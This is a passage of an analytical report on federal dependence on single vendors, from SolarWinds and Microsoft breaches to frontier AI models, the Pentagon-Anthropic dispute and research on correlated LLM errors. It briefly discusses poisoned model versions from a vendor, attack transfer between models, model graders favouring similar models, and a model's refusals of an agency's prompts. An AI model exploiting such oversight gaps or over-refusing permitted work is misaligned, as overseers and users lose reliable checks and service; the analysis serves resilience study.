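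This is direct evidence for a limited form of the isolation that Randal Picker had recommended in 2004. The protected networks ran the same tampered software as the others, so diversity does not explain their safety. Their operators only had to stop one server from reaching the internet, not disconnect every computer. Ramakrishna had told Wyden's office that Orion did not need to contact unknown servers, and that customers would lose only limited functions if it could not contact SolarWinds either. The NSA and NIST, the government's standards institute, already advised organisations to block all traffic they did not need.

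CISA did not say how many networks had escaped in this way. It added that blocking connections does not work against every type of intrusion and might not be feasible for some agencies, given how they operate. For example, blocking connections would not have stopped the attackers from guessing a password to a cloud mailbox. Security practitioners quoted by SC Magazine also doubted that the measure would have been enough on its own, partly because organisations have to maintain sprawling sets of firewall rules.

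Wyden also asked whether CISA could require agencies to block unnecessary outgoing connections from their servers. CISA replied that imposing specific configurations broadly would be impractical because each agency has its own operational needs. But the White House had imposed standard security settings on Windows desktops across the government in 2007, although servers vary more in what they do than desktops. CISA had long advised agencies to divide their internal networks to keep intruders from moving freely between the parts, but it had no data on how many had done so.

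## What officials and critics concluded from SolarWinds and later vendor failures

CISA learned of the back door in December 2020. Its emergency directive of 13 December, *ED 21-01*, told civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off a range of Orion versions at once, the only remedy known at the time, and to confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. CISA did not yet know that some firewalls had already neutralised the back door. It also told agencies at first to assume that attackers had compromised every machine Orion monitored. The order did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or other national security systems, because CISA has no authority over them.

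SolarWinds was preparing clean updates, but CISA forbade agencies to install them until it gave permission. Prompt patching is the usual remedy for a shared flaw, but this attack had spread through updates, and a genuine signature no longer proved that an update was safe. By 6 January 2021 the NSA had examined a new version and verified that the known malicious code was gone, and CISA let most agencies run it if they accepted the remaining risk. CISA warned that the attackers had studied Orion's code long enough to probably be able to find other flaws in it.

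One order could cover every affected agency because all of them ran the same product. The investigation was harder. The White House set up a coordination group of CISA, the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence's office, with help from the NSA. Agencies later told GAO that sharing information had often been slow and difficult, and that the evidence was limited because they had preserved different amounts of data. These differences in record-keeping hampered the investigation and did nothing to stop the attackers.

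### New rules for vendors, and what became of them

In December 2020, the month the compromise was discovered, GAO also reported that none of 23 civilian agencies had fully adopted a set of basic practices for managing supply-chain risk. It made 145 recommendations. By May 2021, six agencies had reported back to GAO, and none of them had fully carried out its recommendations. These practices might have reduced the damage, but an agency that vetted its suppliers carefully would still have received the tampered software update.

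President Biden's executive order of May 2021 therefore dealt partly with how vendors make their software. In September 2022, the White House budget office issued guidance directing agencies to use software built according to good security practice, according to CrowdStrike's 2024 review of federal policy. Officials also promoted the software bill of materials, a list of a product's components that helps an agency find out whether it depends on a library with a known flaw. Such a list would not have exposed the Orion back door, because the attackers had hidden it in one of SolarWinds' own files. Protecting the vendor's build system addresses that attack much more directly.

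These measures did not limit how many agencies could depend on one vendor. NIST guidance mentioned reliance on a single supplier as a possible source of vulnerability, but CrowdStrike complained that the references were minor and lacked definitions. Officials had mostly treated the SolarWinds compromise as a problem of poorly protected software production and too little checking by buyers.

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. According to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025), a court threw out most of the allegations in July 2024 but allowed some fraud claims about cybersecurity disclosures to proceed. The SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims on 20 November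 2025. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said that it had used its discretion and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The outcome leaves it unclear what a vendor risks by overstating its security.

American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders had feared the SEC would use honest internal risk assessments as evidence against the people who wrote them. That would have given security staff a reason to stop recording weaknesses. This is a serious objection to enforcing disclosure this way, but not to every form of vendor liability.

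In January 2026 CISA closed the SolarWinds directive along with nine others. According to HSToday, CISA decided that the directive had achieved its purpose and that changes in practice had made it obsolete. Former employees told ProPublica in 2026 that cuts had left FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal use, little more than a rubber stamp. The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, replied that it now had stronger oversight.

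FedRAMP had problems with large vendors before that. Dudley and Burke (2026) reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* that Microsoft had failed for years to fully explain how one of its biggest cloud products protected sensitive data as it moved between servers. Reviewers complained in 2024 that they lacked proper documentation and could not vouch for the product's security, but FedRAMP approved it.

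### Whether SolarWinds confirmed the 2003 warning

The Orion attackers reached many agencies through one vendor, as Geer and colleagues had warned could happen. The warning looks too mild in one respect, because Orion was far less common than Windows. A tampered update has no threshold like the George Mason team's 43%. The vendor sends it directly to each customer, so a back door in a product with 10% of the market can reach that entire 10%.

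But the 2003 report was mainly about cascade failures, and nothing in the Orion attack spread by itself. The report's 50% cap applied to operating systems, so a government that followed it could still have run Orion everywhere. Excessive trust in Orion and in signed tokens also caused more of the damage than the use of identical software did. Early in the investigation, CISA was looking into incidents with apparently the same token abuse in which investigators had found no tampered copy of Orion. Networks that blocked Orion's connections escaped the attack even though they ran the same software.

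The attackers also pursued very few of the organisations they could have entered. Suppose 40 agencies run a product with a back door, and the attackers have enough staff to work inside nine. If half of the agencies switch to another product, the attackers can still spy on nine of the remaining 20, but those would probably include only four or five of the nine they most wanted.

That calculation applies only to espionage. CrowdStrike observed that the attackers in several recent breaches could have used destructive software against thousands of victims but chose not to. The Orion attackers' restraint is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the warning, even though they did a different kind of harm from the one Geer and colleagues described.

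Some critics of Microsoft have used the case carelessly. NetChoice, a technology trade group, listed SolarWinds among "major Microsoft breaches", although Orion was another company's product and a Microsoft service was only one of the things the attackers exploited. Paul Rosenzweig, a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, chose a better example when he revived the monoculture argument ten months after the breach. *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* (Rosenzweig, 2021) cited an attack on Microsoft's Exchange mail server.

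### From one flaw in many servers to one key for many mailboxes

In March 2021 Microsoft reported that attackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange Server, which organisations run on their own machines to handle email. The attackers could connect to a server from outside, give themselves greater privileges, and then install a web shell, a small program for controlling the machine remotely. The White House blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security.

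This was a technology attack, and it fits the 2003 argument much better than Orion does. Every copy of the affected versions contained Microsoft's programming errors, while an agency using another company's mail server did not have them. Patching closed the flaws, as it ordinarily does. But as GAO explained, it did not remove a web shell that attackers had already installed, so anyone who patched late also had to search for intruders.

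The Exchange attackers still had to break into each server separately. In 2023, Chinese hackers avoided that step for email kept in Microsoft's cloud by obtaining one of Microsoft's own signing keys and using it to forge sign-in tokens. The key opened mailboxes at many organisations, which had no flaw of their own to patch. Each certificate that the Orion attackers stole in 2020 had worked only for the organisation it came from.

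The hackers read email in May and June 2023. Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Representative Don Bacon, according to The Washington Times (2024). They also took about 60,000 messages from the State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, counted 22 victim organisations around the world. *Revising the Cyber Monoculture Risk*, a trade-group blog post from the Disruptive Competition Project, misreported these as 22 federal agencies.

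The board blamed a "cascade of security failures" at Microsoft, meaning a series of mistakes inside the company, not a self-spreading attack. The House Committee on Homeland Security used the phrase in the title of its 2024 hearing, *A Cascade of Security Failures*. The board's finding weakens the argument that a large provider can be trusted to have the best defences. It does not settle whether agencies should stop using Microsoft or Microsoft should improve its security.

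A single vendor can provide some of the protection that comes from using several. If ten agencies use the same email service but each has its own signing key, a thief who steals one key can open only that agency's mailboxes. The benefit disappears if the vendor stores all ten keys in one place and the thief breaks into it.

### The CrowdStrike update of 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, the security company that had analysed the tampering at SolarWinds, sent a faulty update to customers who used its software on Windows. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers by Microsoft's estimate, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations that the public relies on, and airlines and hospitals had to cancel flights and appointments. No attacker was involved, and the harm was a loss of service. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but recovery took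 far longer because technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

This fault crashed machines almost immediately, so CrowdStrike could have spared 99% of its customers by sending the update to the other 1% first and waiting an hour. The same precaution would not have caught the Orion back door, which did nothing for about two weeks and then went unrecognised for months. To be safe from it, a customer would have had to postpone updates for most of a year, which would have left every newly discovered flaw open to attackers like those who exploited Exchange. Delaying updates is therefore a poor defence against a hidden back door, though organisations can reasonably test updates for crashes before installing them widely.

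### An exercise with two imaginary agencies

On 11 April 2024, three months before the CrowdStrike outage, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law held a tabletop exercise to study how dependence on one vendor affects an attack on the government. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an attack without touching real computers. Schwartz, Banghart and McGiff wrote the Center's report, *Addressing Concentration Risk in Federal IT*.

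One team played hackers backed by the Chinese government. Two others played fictional federal agencies, one of which used much more technology from an invented vendor, OmniCorp, than the other did. A fourth represented the executive branch, and the teams took turns. Ari Schwartz, the Center's coordinator, wrote in Federal News Network that the attackers began with stolen signing keys for OmniCorp's identity system, which all its other products relied on. They moved quickly through the agency that used more OmniCorp products and did serious damage there. The agency with a wider range of vendors suffered much less. Schwartz's article gives no figures for the damage at either agency.

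The choice of stolen keys largely determined this result. The exercise assumed that the dominant vendor had already failed, and an agency that buys less from a failed vendor loses less. To decide how to buy software, an agency also needs to know how often its vendors fail. If each vendor has an independent 5% chance of compromise in a year, an agency that uses four of them will have at least one compromised vendor in 18.5% of years, compared with 5% for an agency that uses only OmniCorp.

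The exercise therefore usefully illustrates how a theft like that of 2023 could develop, but it is weak evidence that agencies are safer overall with different vendors. CrowdStrike, which took part, acknowledged that it was only one scenario. Schwartz went much further, writing that government services and citizens' information are clearly "much better protected" with a variety of vendors. A fairer test would have repeated the exercise with keys stolen from one of the smaller vendors.

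It is also unclear who paid for the exercise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law began in 2017 inside the cybersecurity practice of the law firm Venable, as a nonprofit of the legal type used by trade associations. Its account of its history names no funders. CrowdStrike competes with Microsoft in security software, so at least one participant had a commercial interest in the result. But Schwartz had coordinated an earlier industry coalition whose founders included Microsoft, according to Defense Daily's *Cybersecurity Technology Providers Launch Policy Coalition*. These connections do not show who paid or whether anyone influenced the exercise.

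The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law made more cautious recommendations than Schwartz's article. It wanted NIST to define concentration risk and develop a way to measure it, the White House to have agencies look for it in their systems, and Congress to investigate. John Banghart, writing for the Center, noted that there was no agreed threshold for a monoculture and that people relied on recognising one when they saw it. A year later, after an exercise with officials from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), the Center was still asking for a common definition and a measure.

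### The renewed argument over Microsoft

Critics of federal dependence on Microsoft usually begin with its market share. Rosenzweig cited a study by the research firm Omdia that found Microsoft had about 85% of the government market for office software and 60% for email and calendars. Both figures exceed the 50% cap that Geer and colleagues had proposed for operating systems. By the ecologists' measure, an 85% share means an effective number of about 1.5 suppliers if one rival has all the rest, and slightly more if several rivals divide it. In file storage, Google, Microsoft and Dropbox had roughly equal shares, so agencies can evidently manage some variety.

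Rosenzweig called Omdia independent and disclosed that his consulting firm had clients with an interest in such questions. The CCIA, which had published the 2003 report, cited an Omdia study on vendor diversity in its *Reducing Federal Cybersecurity Risk* (2024). The study's web address, as cited there, is under Omdia's commissioned research, which suggests that an interested party may have paid for it. The 85% estimate is also old. The Daily Wire's *America Needs To Renegotiate Its Most Famous Software Marriage*, an opinion article written around 2026, uses the same number without citing a source.

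In May 2024, Senators Eric Schmitt and Ron Wyden told the Pentagon that its "push towards software monoculture" exposed national security to avoidable risks, and urged it to use more open-source software and more vendors (Schmitt and Wyden, 2024). According to a Newsweek article carried by Magzter, the Pentagon had also replaced a long-running security programme, for which several vendors competed, with tools that Microsoft bundles with its other software. An agency that gets its security tools from the maker of its operating system gives up some of the variety that Marcus Ranum cited in 2003.

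The Pentagon did not take the senators' advice. In May 2026 it announced a five-year, $9.7 billion agreement for Microsoft software and services, according to *Microsoft outage comes after Pentagon signed $9.7b software deal* (Cook, 2026). The article also gives a figure of about $422 million a year, which would total only $2.1 billion over five years. The agreement mostly combined existing purchases, so it formalised a dependence the Pentagon already had.

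The case for staying with one large vendor is reasonable. A cloud provider can fix a flaw once for all its customers, whereas in 2021 every owner of an Exchange server had to install the patch. An agency with one vendor also has fewer connections between different products to secure. Pell, Burley and Siers (2026) accepted in a Brookings podcast, *The guiding objective for addressing cyber risk*, that concentration brings important strengths as well as risks. Schwartz reported that supporters of a single vendor compare it to keeping all the gold at Fort Knox, where guards can protect it better. The comparison is limited because the vendor's software, unlike gold, has to be available to thousands of offices every day.

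In their opinion article in The Daily Wire, Aiden Buzzetti and Evan Swarztrauber argued that the government stayed with Microsoft more because of its terms than because of these strengths. They claimed that running Windows Server on a competitor's cloud can cost up to 400% more than on Microsoft's own. They also wrote that the State Department noticed the 2023 theft only because it paid for the most expensive licence, which included better records of who had opened its email. If so, customers on cheaper licences depended on the State Department to discover a break-in that affected them too.

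An agency that relies on a vendor also relies on the vendor's staff. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Burke, 2025) revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon systems. The engineers gave instructions to American "escorts", who often lacked the expertise to recognise malicious code. The Pentagon's IT agency did not know about the arrangement until reporters asked. The Pentagon has since ended the programme, according to Buzzetti and Swarztrauber. Buying from a second vendor would not have solved this problem by itself, because the Pentagon would have had to check that vendor's staff as well.

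Vendors also have more flaws to fix than they used to. In April 2026 Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft's engineers could not patch the bugs as fast as the model found them, according to a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished that August. Finding so many bugs should eventually make SharePoint safer, but until Microsoft fixes them and customers install the patches, anyone with a similar model can look for the same ones. Attackers had already used SharePoint flaws in 2025 to compromise more than 400 organisations, including the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons.

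On 12 November 2026, agencies lost access to Microsoft's services in an outage that was not caused by an attack. Outlook, Teams and other programs failed around the world, and many were still down 18 hours later. The outage affected the US House of Representatives and Australia's federal police, and London's Metropolitan Police could not take some crime reports online. It was unclear whether the outage had disrupted the Pentagon.

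Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a defect in the Windows configuration of its cloud email service's gateway servers. The defect had caused no trouble until planned maintenance reduced capacity, traffic from Teams moved to the same gateways, and North American use reached its daily peak. The servers then stopped responding. Microsoft's system automatically redistributed the traffic, which would have put more load on the remaining gateways, and heavy load triggered the defect. Identical spares, which Geer had thought adequate against random faults, help little against a fault like this one, which appears in every copy under the same conditions.

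Christopher Steven Marcum, a former White House technology official, complained in FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026) that agencies could only wait for Microsoft. He argued that with open-source software, their own staff could have helped look for the cause. He conceded that open source would not have prevented the failure. It would not make agencies less alike either, since they could all depend on the same open-source mail service. An agency that has to keep working during such an outage needs another way to send messages that does not depend on the same vendor, such as the fax machines some organisations went back to in November.

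## How federal agencies came to rely on a few frontier models

Federal dependence on Microsoft built up over more than twenty years. Agencies adopted frontier models much faster, partly because the companies charged them almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. GSA (2025) called the agreement the first of its kind. The earlier price was $191 a year per user, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. The following week GSA reached a $1 agreement with Anthropic that offered its model Claude to all three branches of government. Google later charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini.

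At these prices agencies had no financial reason to pick just one model, so the offers may have encouraged variety as well as reliance. But agencies also learned little about what heavy use would cost them. When the offers began to expire in autumn 2026, agencies were contending with a dependence on promotional prices, as Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, put it. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by the token, a small piece of text that is often only part of a word, and require no minimum purchase. GSA's *Buy SI*, the government's buying page for what it has started calling "super intelligence", listed these terms on 25 November 2026:

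| Company and product | Price for agencies | Available until |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% discount on tokens | December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | 40% discount on tokens | January 2029 |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI, Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

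Five products do not necessarily mean five independent models, since Perplexity's search service has offered customers a choice of other companies' models.

GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform where federal agencies can try models from several companies. It used to be free, but agencies now pay a fee plus usage costs. The Pentagon has its own platform, GenAI.mil. In early 2026, military staff could use Gemini and ChatGPT on unclassified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude had until recently been the only model authorised on classified systems.

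### What the usage figures measure

In September 2026, GSA said that its AI agreements had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That figure includes everyone with access, and many of them may never have opened one of the tools.

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations were using Claude in late October. It also reports that Claude for Government, the version with the strictest civilian security clearance, had about eight times as many weekly users as in February, and that use across federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year. Anthropic published no starting numbers, so the eightfold rise could be from 1,000 users to 8,000 or from 50,000 to 400,000. The count of 500 combines federal departments with local offices and does not show how widely each one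 uses Claude. A pilot in Utah, for instance, covered ten state agencies but only 34 developers.

Anthropic estimates that its new discount will save governments $1 billion. If that is 40% of the list price, governments would use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list price by January 2029 and pay $1.5 billion for it. Anthropic is the seller, so its estimate may be optimistic.

None of these figures measures dependence. An agency depends on a model if some of its work would stop or get noticeably worse without it. An agency could have thousands of users who would hardly miss the model, or a single system that could not run without it. GSA and the companies have not published how many agencies have a second model ready, which public services rely on a model, or how often contractors build one into products they sell to the government.

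### The layers that agencies can share

Agencies reach a model through several layers of technology, and a failure in each layer affects a different group of them.

| Layer | What it does | Who is exposed to a failure in it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's output for a given input | Every agency using that version, on any cloud |
| Safety filters | Check requests or answers and may block them | Agencies whose version includes the same filters |
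| Serving system | Loads the weights onto machines and distributes requests among them | Agencies using the same service |
| Cloud host | Provides the machines, storage and network | Agencies on that cloud, including those using other models |
| Agent software | Gives the model instructions, data and tools | Agencies using the same software, whichever model it runs on |

Two agencies with separate contracts and separately accredited clouds may still run the same model weights. Suppose one buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service and the other through Google's Vertex AI. Each cloud has its own machines and federal security authorisation, and neither agency can see the other's data. But the authorisation concerns how the cloud protects data and controls access to it, and does not require retraining the model, so Anthropic can give both clouds identical copies of the weights. If that version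 of Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of forged invoice, it will tend to do so at both agencies. Using separate clouds would protect them only against failures of a cloud, such as an outage at Amazon.

The weights may differ because the two clouds may offer different model versions at a given time. The Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security users.

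Agencies can also use different models but depend on the same cloud provider. For example, an agency that uses Gemini and one that uses Claude through Vertex AI both rely on Google's cloud.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit over the Pentagon's use of Claude, describes the filters on two versions of Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. Either the filters or the model's training could have caused the refusals.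 An agency that wants to avoid such refusals needs to know which, because changing the filters would not alter behavior the model learned in training.

### The order to stop using Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

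At 3:47 the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except that agencies that used it more extensively, like the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

Many agencies acted the same day, a Friday. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The State Department told its staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed on Saturday, Veterans Affairs on Tuesday, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the next week. In December 2020, CISA made agencies switch off SolarWinds' Orion software just as abruptly, but attackers had compromised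 Orion, whereas Claude was working normally.

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during combat. He also said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the company's restrictions. A commander would have good reason to object to having to ask, even if the company always agreed.

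Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not do what Michael feared. Once a Claude model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using it.

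The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, which would be a supply-chain compromise by the vendor itself. But it also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its argument against Anthropic depended on whether it trusted the company. If the Pentagon's tests cannot detect a poisoned model, the Pentagon has to trust every other AI supplier in the same way.

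### Two rulings on two designations

The Pentagon had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the President's order and one of the designations on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that on 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael had emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

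Hegseth had made the other designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it while the case went on. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that the majority found the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude's continued use a security risk.

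The two outcomes can coexist because the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, while other agencies are free to buy it. The Department of Health and Human Services announced in February that it would disable Claude, but has since given Anthropic a contract without competition. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

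### How fast agencies could switch

Most civilian agencies cut off Claude within a week, but replacing it may have taken longer. On 2 March, after announcing that it would disable Claude, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it had no complete list of what would stop working.

Judge Lin's first order came after only four weeks, so the civilian agencies were not without Claude for long. The court record lists many instructions to remove it but no public service that failed as a result. Claude may not yet have been essential to these agencies, or their staff may have turned to ChatGPT or Gemini. If Anthropic's growth figures are right, agencies use Claude much more now, and another order to remove it would probably disrupt them more than the one in February did.

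The Pentagon took far longer. On 17 March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 1 May, nine weeks after the President's order, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026).

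The Pentagon's own memo had given it 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 11 September, officials still expected to finish moving classified work off them by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, just over seven months after the order. According to a Korean summary of the BBC's story, the removal was delayed because Claude was in many systems (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

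Much of the difficulty was in the agent software. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Maven, Palantir's military platform for analysing intelligence and helping select targets, used prompts and workflows built with Claude. An instruction that works well with one model may work badly with another, so Palantir could not simply switch to a different model. Trade groups for government contractors told the San Francisco court that their members had to re-engineer products. The members also had no clear guidance on work that Claude had already helped to produce, including code, which blocking the model does not remove.

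A switch could probably take less than seven months. The Pentagon had little reason to hurry, because it was fighting a war and had permission to keep using Claude for six months. But Stanley's statement suggests that it would have been without a replacement for at least several weeks if it had lost Claude overnight. The models on its own systems kept working through the dispute because Anthropic could not turn them off. An agency that uses a model through the vendor's own service would not have that protection if the vendor cut it off or went out of business.

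Michael recalled that Pentagon leaders were startled to realise how much they might depend on one software provider without an alternative. He had worried that the supplier would cut off the military, but the government ended the relationship instead. A contract guaranteeing continued service would have protected against a cutoff by the supplier, but not against the government's own decision to end the relationship.

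While Claude was the only model authorised on the Pentagon's classified networks, those networks had what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a single point of failure. Civilian agencies were better placed because they could get other companies' models for a dollar or less. Because the President announced his order publicly, every agency knew at once that it needed an alternative. If a widely used model had a hidden fault, agencies would keep using it until someone noticed. Switching would then help only if the second model did not have the same fault.

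## Whether different AI models share the same weaknesses

A second model protects against a hidden fault or an attack only if it doesn't share the first model's weaknesses. Geer and colleagues assumed in 2003 that different products would fail differently, and later counts of flaws in operating systems mostly supported that assumption. Nobody can make a similar count for AI models, because their weaknesses are spread through billions of learned numbers. Researchers have to infer these weaknesses from how the models behave.

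Researchers have studied two kinds of shared weakness. Models make correlated mistakes if they tend to get the same ordinary questions wrong when nobody is attacking them. They share a vulnerability if an attack developed on one also works on another, which is called attack transfer. Correlated mistakes can make systems work incorrectly, as when two agencies' models overlook the same kind of forged invoice. Attack transfer can also expose agencies' secrets or disrupt their service. Evidence of one does not prove the other, since two models could both be wrong about an obscure tax rule but be vulnerable to different attacks.

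### Mistakes that models have in common

The study of correlated mistakes grew out of work on hiring and lending. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed what happens when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. They noted that the comparison with crop monocultures was already well established in computer security, but showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a pest or an attacker. In their model, two firms each hire one person, and each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is slightly more accurate. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet under some conditions they would hire better people on average if both used their own judgment. When they share a ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the runner-up on a list that may be wrong, instead of making a fresh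 assessment.

Using models from several companies provides an independent check only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two public leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

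Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. But some matches are hard to explain this way. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

A second model is still useful as a check despite these figures. An agency that investigates whenever two models disagree will catch every mistake that only one of them makes. At the Helm rate, it will also catch 40% of the mistakes on questions that both get wrong.

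How much choosing models from different companies helps to avoid shared errors depends on the leaderboard. In the researchers' regression for Helm, having the same developer raised the rate of matching errors by only 2 percentage points, while the rate rose by about 14 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added only 5 points, while a shared developer added 7 and a shared basic design added 8.

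Kim and colleagues measured how similar the wrong answers were, but not how often two models fail on the same question in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a score that covers both:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, the score is 0.5, because the match rate is 9 percentage points above 82% out of a possible 18. The full version of the score also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

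Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also found that models used as graders give higher marks to models that resemble them. One grader from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model 41%. An agency that uses one model to approve another's work could therefore get too favourable a result, even if the two come from different companies.

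Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied decisions instead of test answers by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how closely the remaining behaviour matched in each of the 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs behaved more alike, while having the same developer made no statistically significant difference. This similarity limited the benefit of combining models. The variance of one model's remaining behaviour was 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010.

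The unexplained behaviour could include sensible reactions to a trend, so it was not necessarily wrong. The 21 pairs are also not independent observations, because each model appears in six of them, and a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect of sharing a developer. The study therefore provides better support for the link with capability than for the idea that the developer is irrelevant.

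Ross and colleagues also simulated whole markets. In each, some traders all ran on the same AI model and others traded at random. When the information was accurate, the AI traders' similar behaviour was an advantage, and having more of them kept prices closer to true value. When every AI trader received the same false commentary that the asset was overvalued, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

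Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This is weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than it appears, because each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, which is the same for all three models. Forecasters who always gave answers close to 50%, with small independent variations, would have almost perfectly correlated errors. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

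### Mistakes that come from shared data

Models from different companies may fail in the same ways because they learned from much of the same public text. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when models trained on one dataset can be made to fail in different ways. Retraining on the same data can produce a model that avoids a mistake if the mistake depends on chance events during training, but not if the data lack the necessary examples.

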